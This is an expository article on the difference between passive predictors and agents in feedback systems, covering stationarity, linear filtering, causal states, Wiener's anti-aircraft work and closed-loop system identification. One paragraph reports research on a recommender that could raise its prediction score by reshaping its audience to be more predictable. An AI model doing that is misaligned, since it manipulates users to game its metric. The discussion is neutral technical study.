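# Passive Prediction and Agency in Stationary Feedback Systems

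## What is meant by a stationary process, a predictor and an agent

A predictor takes in observations and forecasts the next ones. An agent also takes in observations, but its outputs, called actions, help determine what it observes afterwards. Changing the formula used to forecast tides does not affect the tides, whereas changing a heater's switching rule changes the temperatures its sensor later records. The distinction arises in fields that model systems in feedback with their surroundings, such as control engineering, statistics, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions.

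The distinction between a predictor and an agent is not always clear in practice. People act on forecasts, and a temperature record from a heated room can look just like one from a system nobody controls. The word "stationary" adds to the confusion because different fields apply it to different things.

### Stationary series

A stochastic process is a collection of random variables indexed by time, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as the daily high temperatures in a city. The process is strictly stationary if shifting time changes none of its joint distributions, so that the values on any group of days have the same joint distribution as the values s days later, for every s. City temperatures are not stationary, because their distribution in July differs from that in December. The process Xₜ = 0.5·Xₜ₋₁ + noise, in which each day's value is half the previous day's plus fresh noise, is stationary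 if the noise always comes from the same distribution and the process has run long enough that its starting value no longer matters. Its values still vary and depend on one another, so today's value helps predict tomorrow's.

Wide-sense stationarity is a weaker condition. The mean must be constant, and the covariance between two values may depend only on the gap between them. For example, a series of independent draws could alternate between a coin flip worth +1 or −1 and a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. This series is wide-sense stationary because its means, variances and covariances never change. It is not strictly stationary, because odd and even draws have different distributions. Strict stationarity implies wide-sense stationarity whenever the variance is finite, and the two are equivalent for Gaussian processes.

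Neither property guarantees that a forecaster can learn the process from one long record. That requires the process to be ergodic, meaning that averages along a single run converge to averages over the whole distribution. Repeated tosses of one coin are ergodic. Suppose instead that someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The result is strictly stationary with an overall 50% chance of heads, but the share of heads in each run converges to either 90% or 10%. More generally, *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components*, a lecture chapter, shows how to write a stationary distribution as a mixture of ergodic ones, each on its own part of the state space. A forecaster with one record can learn only the component that produced it.

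Machine-learning theory often starts from the strongest assumption in common use, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like rolls of one die. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that in supervised learning this assumption excludes, in theory, any effect of a learner's outputs on its later data. Strictly, the exclusion comes from a stronger reading of the assumption, that the distribution is the same whichever learner is running. For example, a shop that charges the same price every day may well see i.i.d. demand, but at another price it would see i.i.d. demand from a different distribution.

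### Policy and response law

Write aₜ for a system's output at step t, oₜ for the observation that follows, and hₜ₋₁ for the history of outputs and observations before step t. The outputs may be motor commands, prices or forecasts. Two rules then generate everything that happens. The policy, π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁), gives the probability of the next output given the history. The response law, ρ(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ), gives the probability of the next observation given the history and the latest output. If the policy has nothing to go on except the history and its own randomness, the probability of a whole interaction is the product of the two over time:

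P(a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · ρ(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ), for t = 1, …, n.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, arrive at this form by coupling two systems so that each takes the other's outputs as its inputs. The systems form a closed loop when outputs affect later observations and observations affect later outputs. This description fits systems as varied as a mouse chasing food in a maze, a vacuum-cleaning robot and a ribosomal complex that synthesises proteins, all of which Ortega and Tishby (2016) list in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*.

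*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses that an environment yields a joint distribution over actions and observations only when combined with a policy. The environment alone therefore does not define a process. For example, we cannot say how often a room is warm until we specify how its heater runs.

Ortega and Braun's agent has its own predictive model of the observations, which may be wrong, but the product does not include this model. An agent's expectations affect the process only through its outputs. A forecaster's output is its forecast, so a forecaster also has a policy in this formal sense.

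What makes a predictor passive is the response law. If ρ does not depend on the outputs, the observations have a distribution of their own, P(o₁, …, oₙ), and the forecasting rule multiplies it by a separate factor that anyone can change without disturbing the series. Information theorists use the same split. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) credits the information theorist James Massey with the two-factor form for a pair of series, and notes that one factor reduces to an ordinary distribution when the other series has no influence. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, survey the measure that Massey defined for such pairs. In the present notation it is

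I(aⁿ → oⁿ) = Σₜ I(a₁, …, aₜ ; oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

where I stands for mutual information. Each term counts how much the outputs so far add to what past observations already provide about the next one. For a passive predictor that works from past observations alone, every term is zero.

### Three assumptions under one name

When the two factors are considered separately, "stationary" can refer to the observed series, the response law or the policy. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) contrast two uses of the word in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. In time-series analysis, it means that the distribution of any stretch of the series stays the same when the stretch is shifted in time. In reinforcement learning, it means that the environment is fixed, so any given policy performs equally well whenever it runs. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary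 Environments* (2019) uses the word for fixed transition and reward functions, and also for a policy that applies the same decision rule at every step.

One of these assumptions can easily hold while another fails. In reinforcement learning, the response law is usually fixed while the policy changes during training. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this makes the data drift even though the environment stays the same. The random policy early in training reaches only states near the starting point, and better policies later reach states further away. To test whether such drift does lasting harm, they corrupted the training data of an image classifier for the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes. Accuracy on the training images recovered almost completely, but accuracy on new images stayed lower.

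Other researchers deliberately ignore this kind of drift. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows the distribution of states and the data-collecting policy to vary over time, and tests only for changes in the best long-run reward each action can lead to.

The response law can also change under a fixed policy, as when a heater loses power over the years but its switching rule stays the same. If the controller instead runs the heater for longer as it weakens, the temperature record may remain stationary even though both the response law and the policy are changing. A fixed response law and a fixed policy do not guarantee a stationary series either. A running total of coin flips follows the same rule at every step, but its variance grows without limit.

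Calling a law "fixed" is meaningful only if the law depends on some limited state and gives the same probabilities whenever that state recurs. Otherwise any drifting law would count as a fixed function of complete histories, because the length of a complete history reveals the date. What belongs in the state is partly a modelling choice. Chandak and colleagues imagine a robot that earns 8 for doing a daily task at a walk and 10 at a run, where running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's earnings at either pace. The task seems to change from day to day, but one fixed law describes it if the state includes motor wear. They call change from outside causes passive and change from the system's own past actions active. A method that mistakes active change for passive will choose running every day and make the damage worse. However, including the wear in the state conflicts with an assumption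 of standard methods for a single long run. These methods assume ergodicity, which implies that every state can recur, and worn motors do not become new again.

The same issue arises with policies. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the policies of online learning algorithms often depend on the history and change over time. But the whole learning algorithm, including its updates, is a single rule that maps histories to actions.

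### One loop, many processes

A small example shows how a loop can pass for an ordinary stationary series. A sensor reads a room once an hour as cold or warm, and a heater is on or off for the hour that follows. The response law gives these chances that the next reading is warm:

| Last reading | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Warm | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose the policy switches the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. If p is the chance that the room is warm now, the chance that it is warm an hour later is 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 − 0.3p. If the room starts cold, the chance in successive hours is 0.80, 0.56, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.62, approaching 8/13, or about 0.615. The gap from 8/13 shrinks to 30% of its size each hour, so the starting temperature soon stops mattering. From then on the readings form a stationary and ergodic series.

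An outside observer who records only the temperature finds that warm follows cold 80% of the time and warm follows warm 50% of the time. These two numbers describe the series completely and allow the best forecasts that can be made from the readings. They combine the effects of the policy and the response law, and the same readings could have come from a system with no heater.

If the heater is then left off permanently, the response law is still the same table, but the chance of warmth an hour ahead becomes 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p), and in the long run the room is warm one hour in six. This is a second stationary process with its own statistics, and a forecaster who had fitted the old log would immediately make inaccurate predictions. The response law defines a family of processes, one for each policy.

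If a loop has finitely many states, a fixed response law, and a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, it settles into stationary statistics when every state can eventually lead to every other and the loop is not periodic. Other loops may not settle. For example, a heater on a 24-hour timer gives statistics that repeat daily but are not stationary.

### Seeing an action and setting one

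To say that an output affects a process, we must distinguish conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on an output a means selecting the cases in a record where a occurred and looking at what followed. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the output from outside its usual causes, so that it carries no evidence about them. If a tenant turns the heater on whenever the radio forecasts frost, a log of heater use and temperature may link "heater on" with cold rooms, even though turning the heater on warms the room. In the product, do(aₜ) replaces the policy's factor at step t with the chosen value and leaves the response law unchanged. Conditioning and intervening give the same result when the history contains everything the policy responded to, but can differ when the log omits something it responded to, such as the tenant's forecast. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking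 the foundations*, argue that a model that generates actions must therefore treat them as interventions and use ordinary conditioning only for data from outside. They illustrate this with a guessing game called the prize-or-frog problem.

### No influence, incidental influence and selected influence

An output influences the process if two settings of it, do(a) and do(a′), lead to different distributions of later observations. A tide table is a passive predictor because changing its figures would not affect the tides.

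A published traffic forecast, by contrast, can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a navigation service predicts a jam on a bridge at five o'clock, some drivers take the tunnel instead, and the jam never forms. The model behind this forecast is a performative predictor, but its engineers chose it because it fitted past traffic, without rewarding it for diverting drivers. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of change in the traffic auto-induced distributional shift. They do not regard it as bad in itself, since a successful collision warning also prevents the collision it predicts.

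A predictor can benefit from this kind of influence. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. In their terms, the incentive to change the audience is *present* if doing so would improve the score, and *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. If the incentive is absent, or present but not revealed, any shift in the audience is a by-product.

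A thermostat has its switching rule because of how the rule affects the room. The manufacturer chose a rule that keeps the room warm eight hours in thirteen over one that keeps it warm one hour in six. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes the general aim as choosing a policy that makes the resulting distribution over interactions desirable. A designer, a training algorithm or natural selection can select the policy.

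The response law is enough to distinguish the tide table from the traffic forecast. Distinguishing the traffic forecast from the thermostat requires knowing why each policy is in place, which cannot be determined from the product of policy and response law. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this question by counting any rule from histories to actions as an agent, which would include a program that prints tide tables. A narrower working definition reserves the word for a system whose policy affects the process it observes and was selected because of that effect. The thermostat meets this definition, though whether it deserves to be called an agent is disputed.

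## Predicting a stationary process from outside

A passive predictor's forecasts don't change the series, so an engineer can fairly compare any number of forecasting rules on one record. Finding the best rule is then an ordinary minimisation problem. The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov, in the Soviet Union, and Norbert Wiener, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solved it for linear rules in the early 1940s. Kolmogorov published in 1941, and Wiener came to the problem through anti-aircraft gunnery.

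### Linear prediction from correlations

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, recalls that the first predictors he designed with the engineer Julian Bigelow could anticipate a smooth curve very closely, but the better a device did this, the more easily a small roughness in the curve set it oscillating. The right compromise between accuracy on smooth curves and stability on rough ones depended on the statistics of the series. Wiener could use those statistics to write down the mean square error of any candidate predictor and look for the one that minimized it.

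The calculation is easiest in discrete time. Suppose the series has mean zero and is wide-sense stationary, so the covariance between two values k steps apart is a fixed number R(k). A linear predictor forecasts the value h steps ahead as a weighted sum of the last m values:

x̂(t+h) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t−1) + … + wₘ₋₁x(t−m+1).

Multiplying out the expected squared error leaves only weights and covariances:

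E[(x(t+h) − x̂(t+h))²] = R(0) − 2 Σᵢ wᵢR(h+i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼR(i−j).

This is a quadratic function of the weights. Setting its derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives m equations for m unknowns:

Σⱼ wⱼR(i−j) = R(h+i), for i = 0, …, m−1.

These are a discrete form of the Wiener–Hopf equations. They require the forecast error to be uncorrelated with every past value used, since the forecaster could use any remaining correlation to reduce the error further. Solving them with known correlations gives the filter, which is the list of weights.

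An example is the process x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + noise, where the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If its variance is a constant v, then v = 0.64v + 1, so v = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78 and R(k) ≈ 2.78 × 0.8ᵏ. For a one-step forecast from the last two values, dividing the equations by R(0) gives w₀ + 0.8w₁ = 0.8 and 0.8w₀ + w₁ = 0.64. The solution is w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 0. The older value gets no weight because it adds nothing to what the latest value already provides.

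The best forecast h steps ahead is 0.8ʰ·x(t). Its error comes from the shocks that arrive after time t. Each shock is multiplied by 0.8 at every later step, so the error variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … + 0.64ʰ⁻¹.

| Steps ahead | Forecast if x(t) = 5 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.75 |

The error variance approaches 2.78, the variance of the series. Always forecasting the mean would give that same error variance, so at ten steps the latest value barely improves the forecast.

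Because the process is stationary, R(k) depends only on the time gap k, so the forecaster can use the same weights at every time. If the process is also ergodic, the forecaster can estimate R(k) by averaging over an old record and apply the result to new data.

If the statistics change, the filter can do worse than always forecasting zero. Suppose the coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and the forecaster does not notice. The variance of the series settles to about 1.04, and the old filter's one-step error variance rises to 1 + 0.6² × 1.04, or about 1.38. The error variance would be 1 with the best new filter and 1.04 with a constant forecast of zero.

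If the coefficient is 1, the series is a random walk, like the running total of coin flips, and has no fixed R(0) to put into the equations. Forecasting is still possible because the steps are stationary, even though the position is not. Wiener gives the random walk as an example of invariance under time shifts because the distribution of its movement over an interval depends only on the interval's length. The best forecast is the current position, with an error variance of h at h steps. The forecaster needs some stationary quantity from which to rebuild the series, but the series itself need not be stationary.

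The linear filter uses only means and covariances. For a Gaussian process, no other rule has a lower mean square error, but non-Gaussian processes may have regularities that a linear rule misses. Wiener and several colleagues later developed a theory of nonlinear prediction, which also gets the statistics for short-term forecasts from long observation.

### Causal states

A forecaster may also want the probabilities of all possible futures instead of a single best number. In that case, how much of the past is worth remembering? Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics, has an exact answer, which Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, set out for series of discrete symbols. Two pasts belong together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

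past ~ past′ exactly when P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. The current causal state is as useful for prediction as the entire past, and no equally accurate model stores less information. In the 0.8 process, all pasts ending in the same value would share a causal state, since earlier values don't affect the prediction.

The Even Process is a less obvious case. It produces 0s and 1s at random, except that 1s between two 0s always come in blocks of even length. For example, 0110 and 011110 can occur but 010 and 01110 cannot. Two causal states describe it once the observer has seen a 0:

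| 1s since the last 0 | Next symbol | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Even number (or none) | 0 with probability ½ | Even |
| Even number (or none) | 1 with probability ½ | Odd |
| Odd number | 1 with certainty | Even |

The process enters the odd state from the even state half the time and always leaves it at the next step. If p is the long-run probability of the even state, then 1 − p = p/2, so the even state has probability 2/3 and the odd state 1/3.

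Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit and a certain outcome carries none. The next symbol is a coin flip in the even state and certain in the odd state, so the process generates 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit of new information per symbol. The memory required is the uncertainty about which state the process is in:

−(2/3)·log₂(2/3) − (1/3)·log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bit.

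This is less information than one yes-or-no answer can carry, but no fixed window of recent symbols can always supply it. If the last hundred symbols are all 1s, the forecaster cannot tell whether the current block has an even or odd length without looking further back. A forecaster who used only the last hundred symbols would therefore sometimes be uncertain when one who tracked a single bit would not.

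An observer who joins the Even Process partway through must first find out which state the process is in. Before seeing any symbols, the observer should give the next one a 2/3 chance of being 1. After one 1 the chance is 3/4, after two it is 2/3 again, and it alternates this way until a 0 reveals the state. The process is stationary, but the observer's forecasts go through a start-up phase with different statistics. Crutchfield and Jurgens show that, after this phase, the sequence of states the observer infers is stationary and ergodic whenever the observed process is.

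As with the linear filter, stationarity lets the forecaster pool observations from different dates. The definition assumes that a given past implies the same future probabilities whenever it occurs, so a forecaster can estimate those probabilities by counting what followed each past in a long record. Without stationarity, the grouping of pasts could differ at every date, and one record would contain only one example for each date.

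Predictions from an outdated model can be badly wrong. The Golden Mean Process also produces 0s and 1s, but a 1 always follows a 0, and after a 1 the two symbols are equally likely. It has the same share of 1s as the Even Process, the same 2/3 bit of new information per symbol and the same 0.92 bit of memory. However, it never produces two 0s in a row, whereas one adjacent pair in six is 00 in the Even Process. If an observer's model is the Golden Mean Process and the source switches to the Even Process, the observer will soon see an event to which the model gives probability zero. Crutchfield and Jurgens analyse this mismatch and have the observer return to a state of complete ignorance each time such an event occurs, which keeps the procedure running but does not correct the model.

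Crutchfield and Jurgens call their observer a cognitive agent, but it does not act on its environment, so it is a passive predictor. They mostly leave models of processes with inputs for later work.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener's own application was less passive. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, to offer his help (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He and Bigelow went on to study how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft had become so fast relative to shells that gunners had to aim well ahead of their targets. A shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive (Najafi and Galison, 2003, an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*).

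The simplest forecast extends the plane's present course in a straight line. Wiener saw much merit in this, because weaving about prolongs the mission and keeps the pilot in danger for longer. But once the first shell has burst, the pilot will probably zigzag or take other evasive action. Wiener thought the gunners' chances would not be very good if pilots could manoeuvre freely and did so as a good poker player would.

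Wiener had reasons to think pilots were more predictable than poker players. A sudden turn at high speed could break up the plane or make the pilot black out. Moving the control surfaces changes the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and then its position. Wiener also expected pilots under the strain of combat to fall back on patterns they had learned in training. These constraints might leave enough regularity in a curved path for a statistical predictor to use.

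The predictor followed a plane for some tens of seconds, calculated statistics from its motion and extrapolated. It treated pilot and plane together as a black box. Najafi and Galison explain that if the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the forecast would be the same whether the cause was a design fault, poor handling or gusts of wind. The predictor used the least-squares theory for stationary series. Wiener's wartime report on this theory was published in 1949 as the book *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*.

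The flight path of a plane under fire does not fit that theory well. A pilot who cannot tell where a shell will burst cannot respond to the forecast used to aim it while the shell is in the air. But the burst affects what the pilot does next, and the predictor uses this new path to make its next forecast. Earlier forecasts thus influence later positions, so the response law depends on the predictor's outputs. If the pilot's habits and the gunners' methods were both fixed, the statistics of the path might still become stationary, much as those of the heated room did. But a more accurate predictor would place shells closer to the plane, which could change the evasive habits from which its designers had taken their correlations.

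Wiener later distinguished two kinds of opponent, a distinction Najafi and Galison discuss. An "Augustinian" opponent, such as nature, may be hard to understand but does not change its rules to defeat us. A "Manichean" opponent bluffs and changes strategy. Prediction from fixed statistics suits the Augustinian kind. Wiener's case for the predictor depended on the idea that physical limits and training would keep a Manichean pilot's behaviour close to Augustinian while a shell was in flight.

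The predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, although officials who saw it found even those forecasts uncanny. Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special equipment to predict curved flight, and that the government used the theory for smoothing data instead. Forecasts of any noisy stationary series get worse further into the future, as the 0.8 process shows, and 20 seconds may have been too far ahead. The short range therefore does not prove that the pilots' reactions to fire limited the predictor.

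Data from one pilot were also of little use for predicting another. Pilots differ in their habits, much as the two coins in the earlier example differ in their bias, and a few tens of seconds is little time to learn the habits of the pilot overhead.

### Prediction as a grade of purposeful behaviour

The project had more influence on theory than on gunnery. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and a goal to reduce that gap. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he and Bigelow turned this idea into a classification of behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only an object's inputs and outputs, and leave its internal structure aside. They divide behaviour repeatedly, each time subdividing the class in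 the middle column:

| Question | Class they divide further | Remaining class |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active: a self-propelled torpedo | Passive: a thrown object |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo that seeks its target | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback: a hand carrying a glass to the mouth | No feedback: a snake's strike, too fast to correct |
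| Does the behaviour extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictive behaviour can be first-order, second-order or higher. The cat needs only first-order prediction because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly because they are capable of higher-order prediction.

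They concede that their definition of purpose is vague. It requires a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They say a clock is not purposeful, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement tends toward no final condition. The philosopher Richard Taylor disputed their account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. As Najafi and Galison summarise the dispute, Taylor thought that the definition excluded nothing, and it is hard to say why it would not cover a clock that breaks down exactly at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and a co-author replied that they were content to call a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, but that it was passive, unlike a guided missile. They thereby kept the classification but conceded much of Taylor's point about the word "purposeful". A dial showing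 where a plane will be in two seconds arguably also reaches a definite correlation with an event, whether or not anyone connects it to a gun.

The 1943 scheme includes prediction only as a refinement of goal-directed feedback, as when a cat extrapolates a mouse's path to catch it. A Wiener–Kolmogorov filter doesn't need a goal to predict. Its weights can be the same whether the predictions are used to aim a gun or just recorded in a table.

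A tide forecaster's corrections affect only later forecasts, whereas a torpedo's course corrections affect its own later inputs, because they change the direction from which it next detects its target, even if the target sails straight on. If these corrections are too strong, they can increase the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots a moving light, receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots again by more, until it misses altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

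## What observation under a fixed policy cannot reveal

An engineer who wants to change how strongly a torpedo corrects its course needs to know how the torpedo responds to its rudder. Records of past runs may not contain that information, even if they are enough to predict every future run under the current steering rule.

For example, suppose an observer of the heated room logs the heater as well as the temperature. The heater runs after every cold reading and never after a warm one, so the log eventually gives only two of the four chances in the response law: 0.8 for a cold room with the heater on, and 0.5 for a warm room with the heater off. The chance for a cold room with the heater off, q, remains unknown. If someone left the heater off permanently, the long-run share of warm hours would be q/(0.5 + q), which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The true share is one in six, but a longer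 log of the same kind would never narrow the range.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. In this log, the chance of warmth under the present policy is identifiable, but q is not.

### Three systems with the same record

The gap is easy to spot when there are only four cases to list. It is harder to spot in a system with continuous values, where the record may include every level of input and output. Suppose a machine's output y depends on its previous output and on an input u:

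y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b is the effect of the action. A regulator sets the input in proportion to the output, u(t) = −k·y(t), where k is the regulator's gain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise.

The record therefore determines a − bk but neither a nor b. Here are three machines that behave identically at a gain of 0.7:

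| Machine | Coefficient at k = 0.7 | Coefficient at k = 0 | Coefficient at k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 1.9, b = 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

At k = 0.7, each machine produces a stationary series with variance 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. The best forecast for each machine is 0.5·y(t), with an error variance of 1. Recording the input does not help, because it is always −0.7 times the output.

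If an engineer switches the regulator off, the machines with b = 1 and b = 2 diverge. After 20 steps, a deviation of 1 grows to about 38 in the first and about 376,000 in the second. The machine with b = 0 behaves as before, because its regulator never had any effect. Raising the gain to 1.2 would be best for the machine with b = 1, because its output would then be pure noise with variance 1. The same change would leave the variance of the machine with b = 2 at 1.33, but high values would then tend to follow low ones.

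Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the general form of this ambiguity. If a and b fit the record, so do a + kγ and b + γ for any number γ. They stress that knowing the gain does not help. Someone who built the regulator and knows that k = 0.7 still has one equation, a − 0.7b = 0.5, and two unknowns. Knowing a from the physics of the machine would be enough, since the equation would then give b.

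### Changing the policy to learn the response

Running the regulator at a second gain also resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the engineer lowers k to 0.4 and finds a coefficient of 0.8. Then a − 0.4b = 0.8 and a − 0.7b = 0.5. Subtracting gives 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows that two gains give a unique answer exactly when they differ.

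With limited data, the size of the difference between the gains also matters. After 1,000 steps at each of the gains 0.7 and 0.4, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 0.11. If the second gain were 0.65, the standard error would be about 0.76, which is too large to distinguish a machine with b = 1 from one with b = 0.

The engineer could instead keep the gain at 0.7 and add a random signal r to the input, so that u(t) = −0.7·y(t) + r(t). The input is no longer an exact multiple of the output, so a regression of the next output on the current output and input recovers both a and b. If r has standard deviation s, the standard error of b after N steps is 1/(s√N). With s = 0.1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps, and the added signal raises the output variance by about 1%. With s = 1, it takes only 100 steps, but the output variance doubles. Because of this trade-off,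 some control methods choose actions partly to learn about the system.

A regulator can sometimes make outside signals unnecessary if it has a more complicated rule. Suppose it responds one step late, with u(t) = −0.7·y(t−1). The output then follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − 0.7b·y(t−1) + noise.

A forecaster who fits the two coefficients finds 1.2 and −0.7, which give a = 1.2 and b = 1. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković prove a general result of this kind for systems with several inputs and outputs in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*. If the regulator is complex enough relative to the model class, and that class includes the true system, the system's own noise is enough to identify the right model. Outside excitation is then unnecessary, though it shortens the experiment. Many engineers had believed that they needed to excite every reference input.

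But the engineer must know how complicated the system is. Suppose the machine's output might also depend directly on y(t−1), with coefficient d. With the delayed regulator, the engineer can then learn only that d − 0.7b = −0.7. A machine with b = 1 and d = 0 fits, but so does one with b = 0 and d = −0.7, which does not respond to its input. Gustavsson and colleagues use a more general example to show that no test on the finished record can distinguish between such machines. A random signal avoids this problem because it varies independently of all past outputs.

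Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, had already derived necessary and sufficient conditions for systems with one input and one output. They assumed the hardest case, in which the feedback is fixed, linear and noise-free, with no external signal.

*Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) considers unknown feedback, such as that of a human operator. It assumes that the inputs and outputs together form a "full rank" process, which roughly means that each has some randomness of its own. The rule u(t) = −0.7·y(t) violates this assumption. If an operator follows the same rule a little unevenly, the assumption holds, because the unevenness plays the same role as the random signal r.

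### Bias when the data are informative

Even a record with enough information can mislead someone who analyses it as if there were no feedback. Gustavsson and colleagues give the example of methods that use the correlation between input and output without specifying which comes first. Applied to a simple loop with no outside signal, these methods return the inverse of the regulator's feedback rule. At a gain of 0.7, the estimate would be −1/0.7, or about −1.43, units of output per unit of input.

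The problem arises because feedback carries past noise into the input. A disturbance raises the output, the regulator reacts, and the input becomes correlated with the disturbance. If the disturbance lasts for several steps, a careless analyst will attribute part of its later effect to the input. Enqvist demonstrates this in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* with 10,000 samples from a simple system under feedback. A model with the right dynamics but an oversimplified description of the noise gave a biased estimate, although without feedback the bias from this simplification would disappear with enough data. A model that also described the noise correctly gave an accurate estimate.

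Engineers deal with this in three main ways. The direct approach ignores the feedback and fits a model to the inputs and outputs, which works if the data are informative and the model describes both the system and the noise well enough. The joint approach treats inputs and outputs together as the products of noise and any outside signal, and recovers the system from the combined model. The indirect approach requires a known regulator and a measured outside signal. It estimates how the whole loop responds to the signal, then works backwards to the system. For the machine above, the first step gives b = 1 and a loop coefficient of 0.5, and the known gain then gives a = 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.2. So knowing the regulator does help once there is outside excitation. Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the common approaches into one prediction-error framework and compares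 what each converges to.

Recent work extends the indirect approach to neural networks. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026), address systems that engineers cannot safely run without a controller. A direct method that scores long simulations has trouble with such systems because small errors can grow. In a simulation of the machine with a = 1.2, for example, a small error grows by 20% at every step.

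Both papers avoid this by building a copy of the known controller into the model. The network learns only a stable part, which represents the loop's response to an outside signal, and the controller would stabilise every model the network can express. Meroi and colleagues report that their method identified unstable systems on which methods without this guarantee diverged, and that it outperformed direct methods when the outside signal was weak. With unlimited data, their method is sure to find the true system only in the linear case. In the nonlinear case, it has a bias that grows roughly with the square of the noise.

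The stability guarantee does not remove the need for an outside signal. All three machines in the table are stable at k = 0.7, so requiring stability under the existing controller would not rule out any of them. In both papers, the experimenter injects a signal, as engineers did in the 1970s.

### The thermostat that hides its furnace

Good control can also remove the correlation between an action and its effect. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of exercises for statistics students, models a house whose owner measures the outside temperature each morning and adjusts the heating and cooling to compensate. In a version with only a furnace, the room's temperature might be the outside temperature, plus the number of degrees the furnace adds, plus a random fluctuation. An owner who wants 20 degrees sets the furnace to add 20 minus the outside temperature, give or take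 a small error. The outside temperature then cancels out:

room = 20 + setting error + fluctuation.

Suppose the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the setting error and the fluctuation each have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The outside temperature then has a correlation of zero with the room temperature and −0.995 with the furnace output. The correlation between the furnace output and the room temperature is only 0.07, and it would be exactly zero if there were no setting error. An observer who looked only at pairs of variables might conclude that the furnace burns fuel without warming the room.

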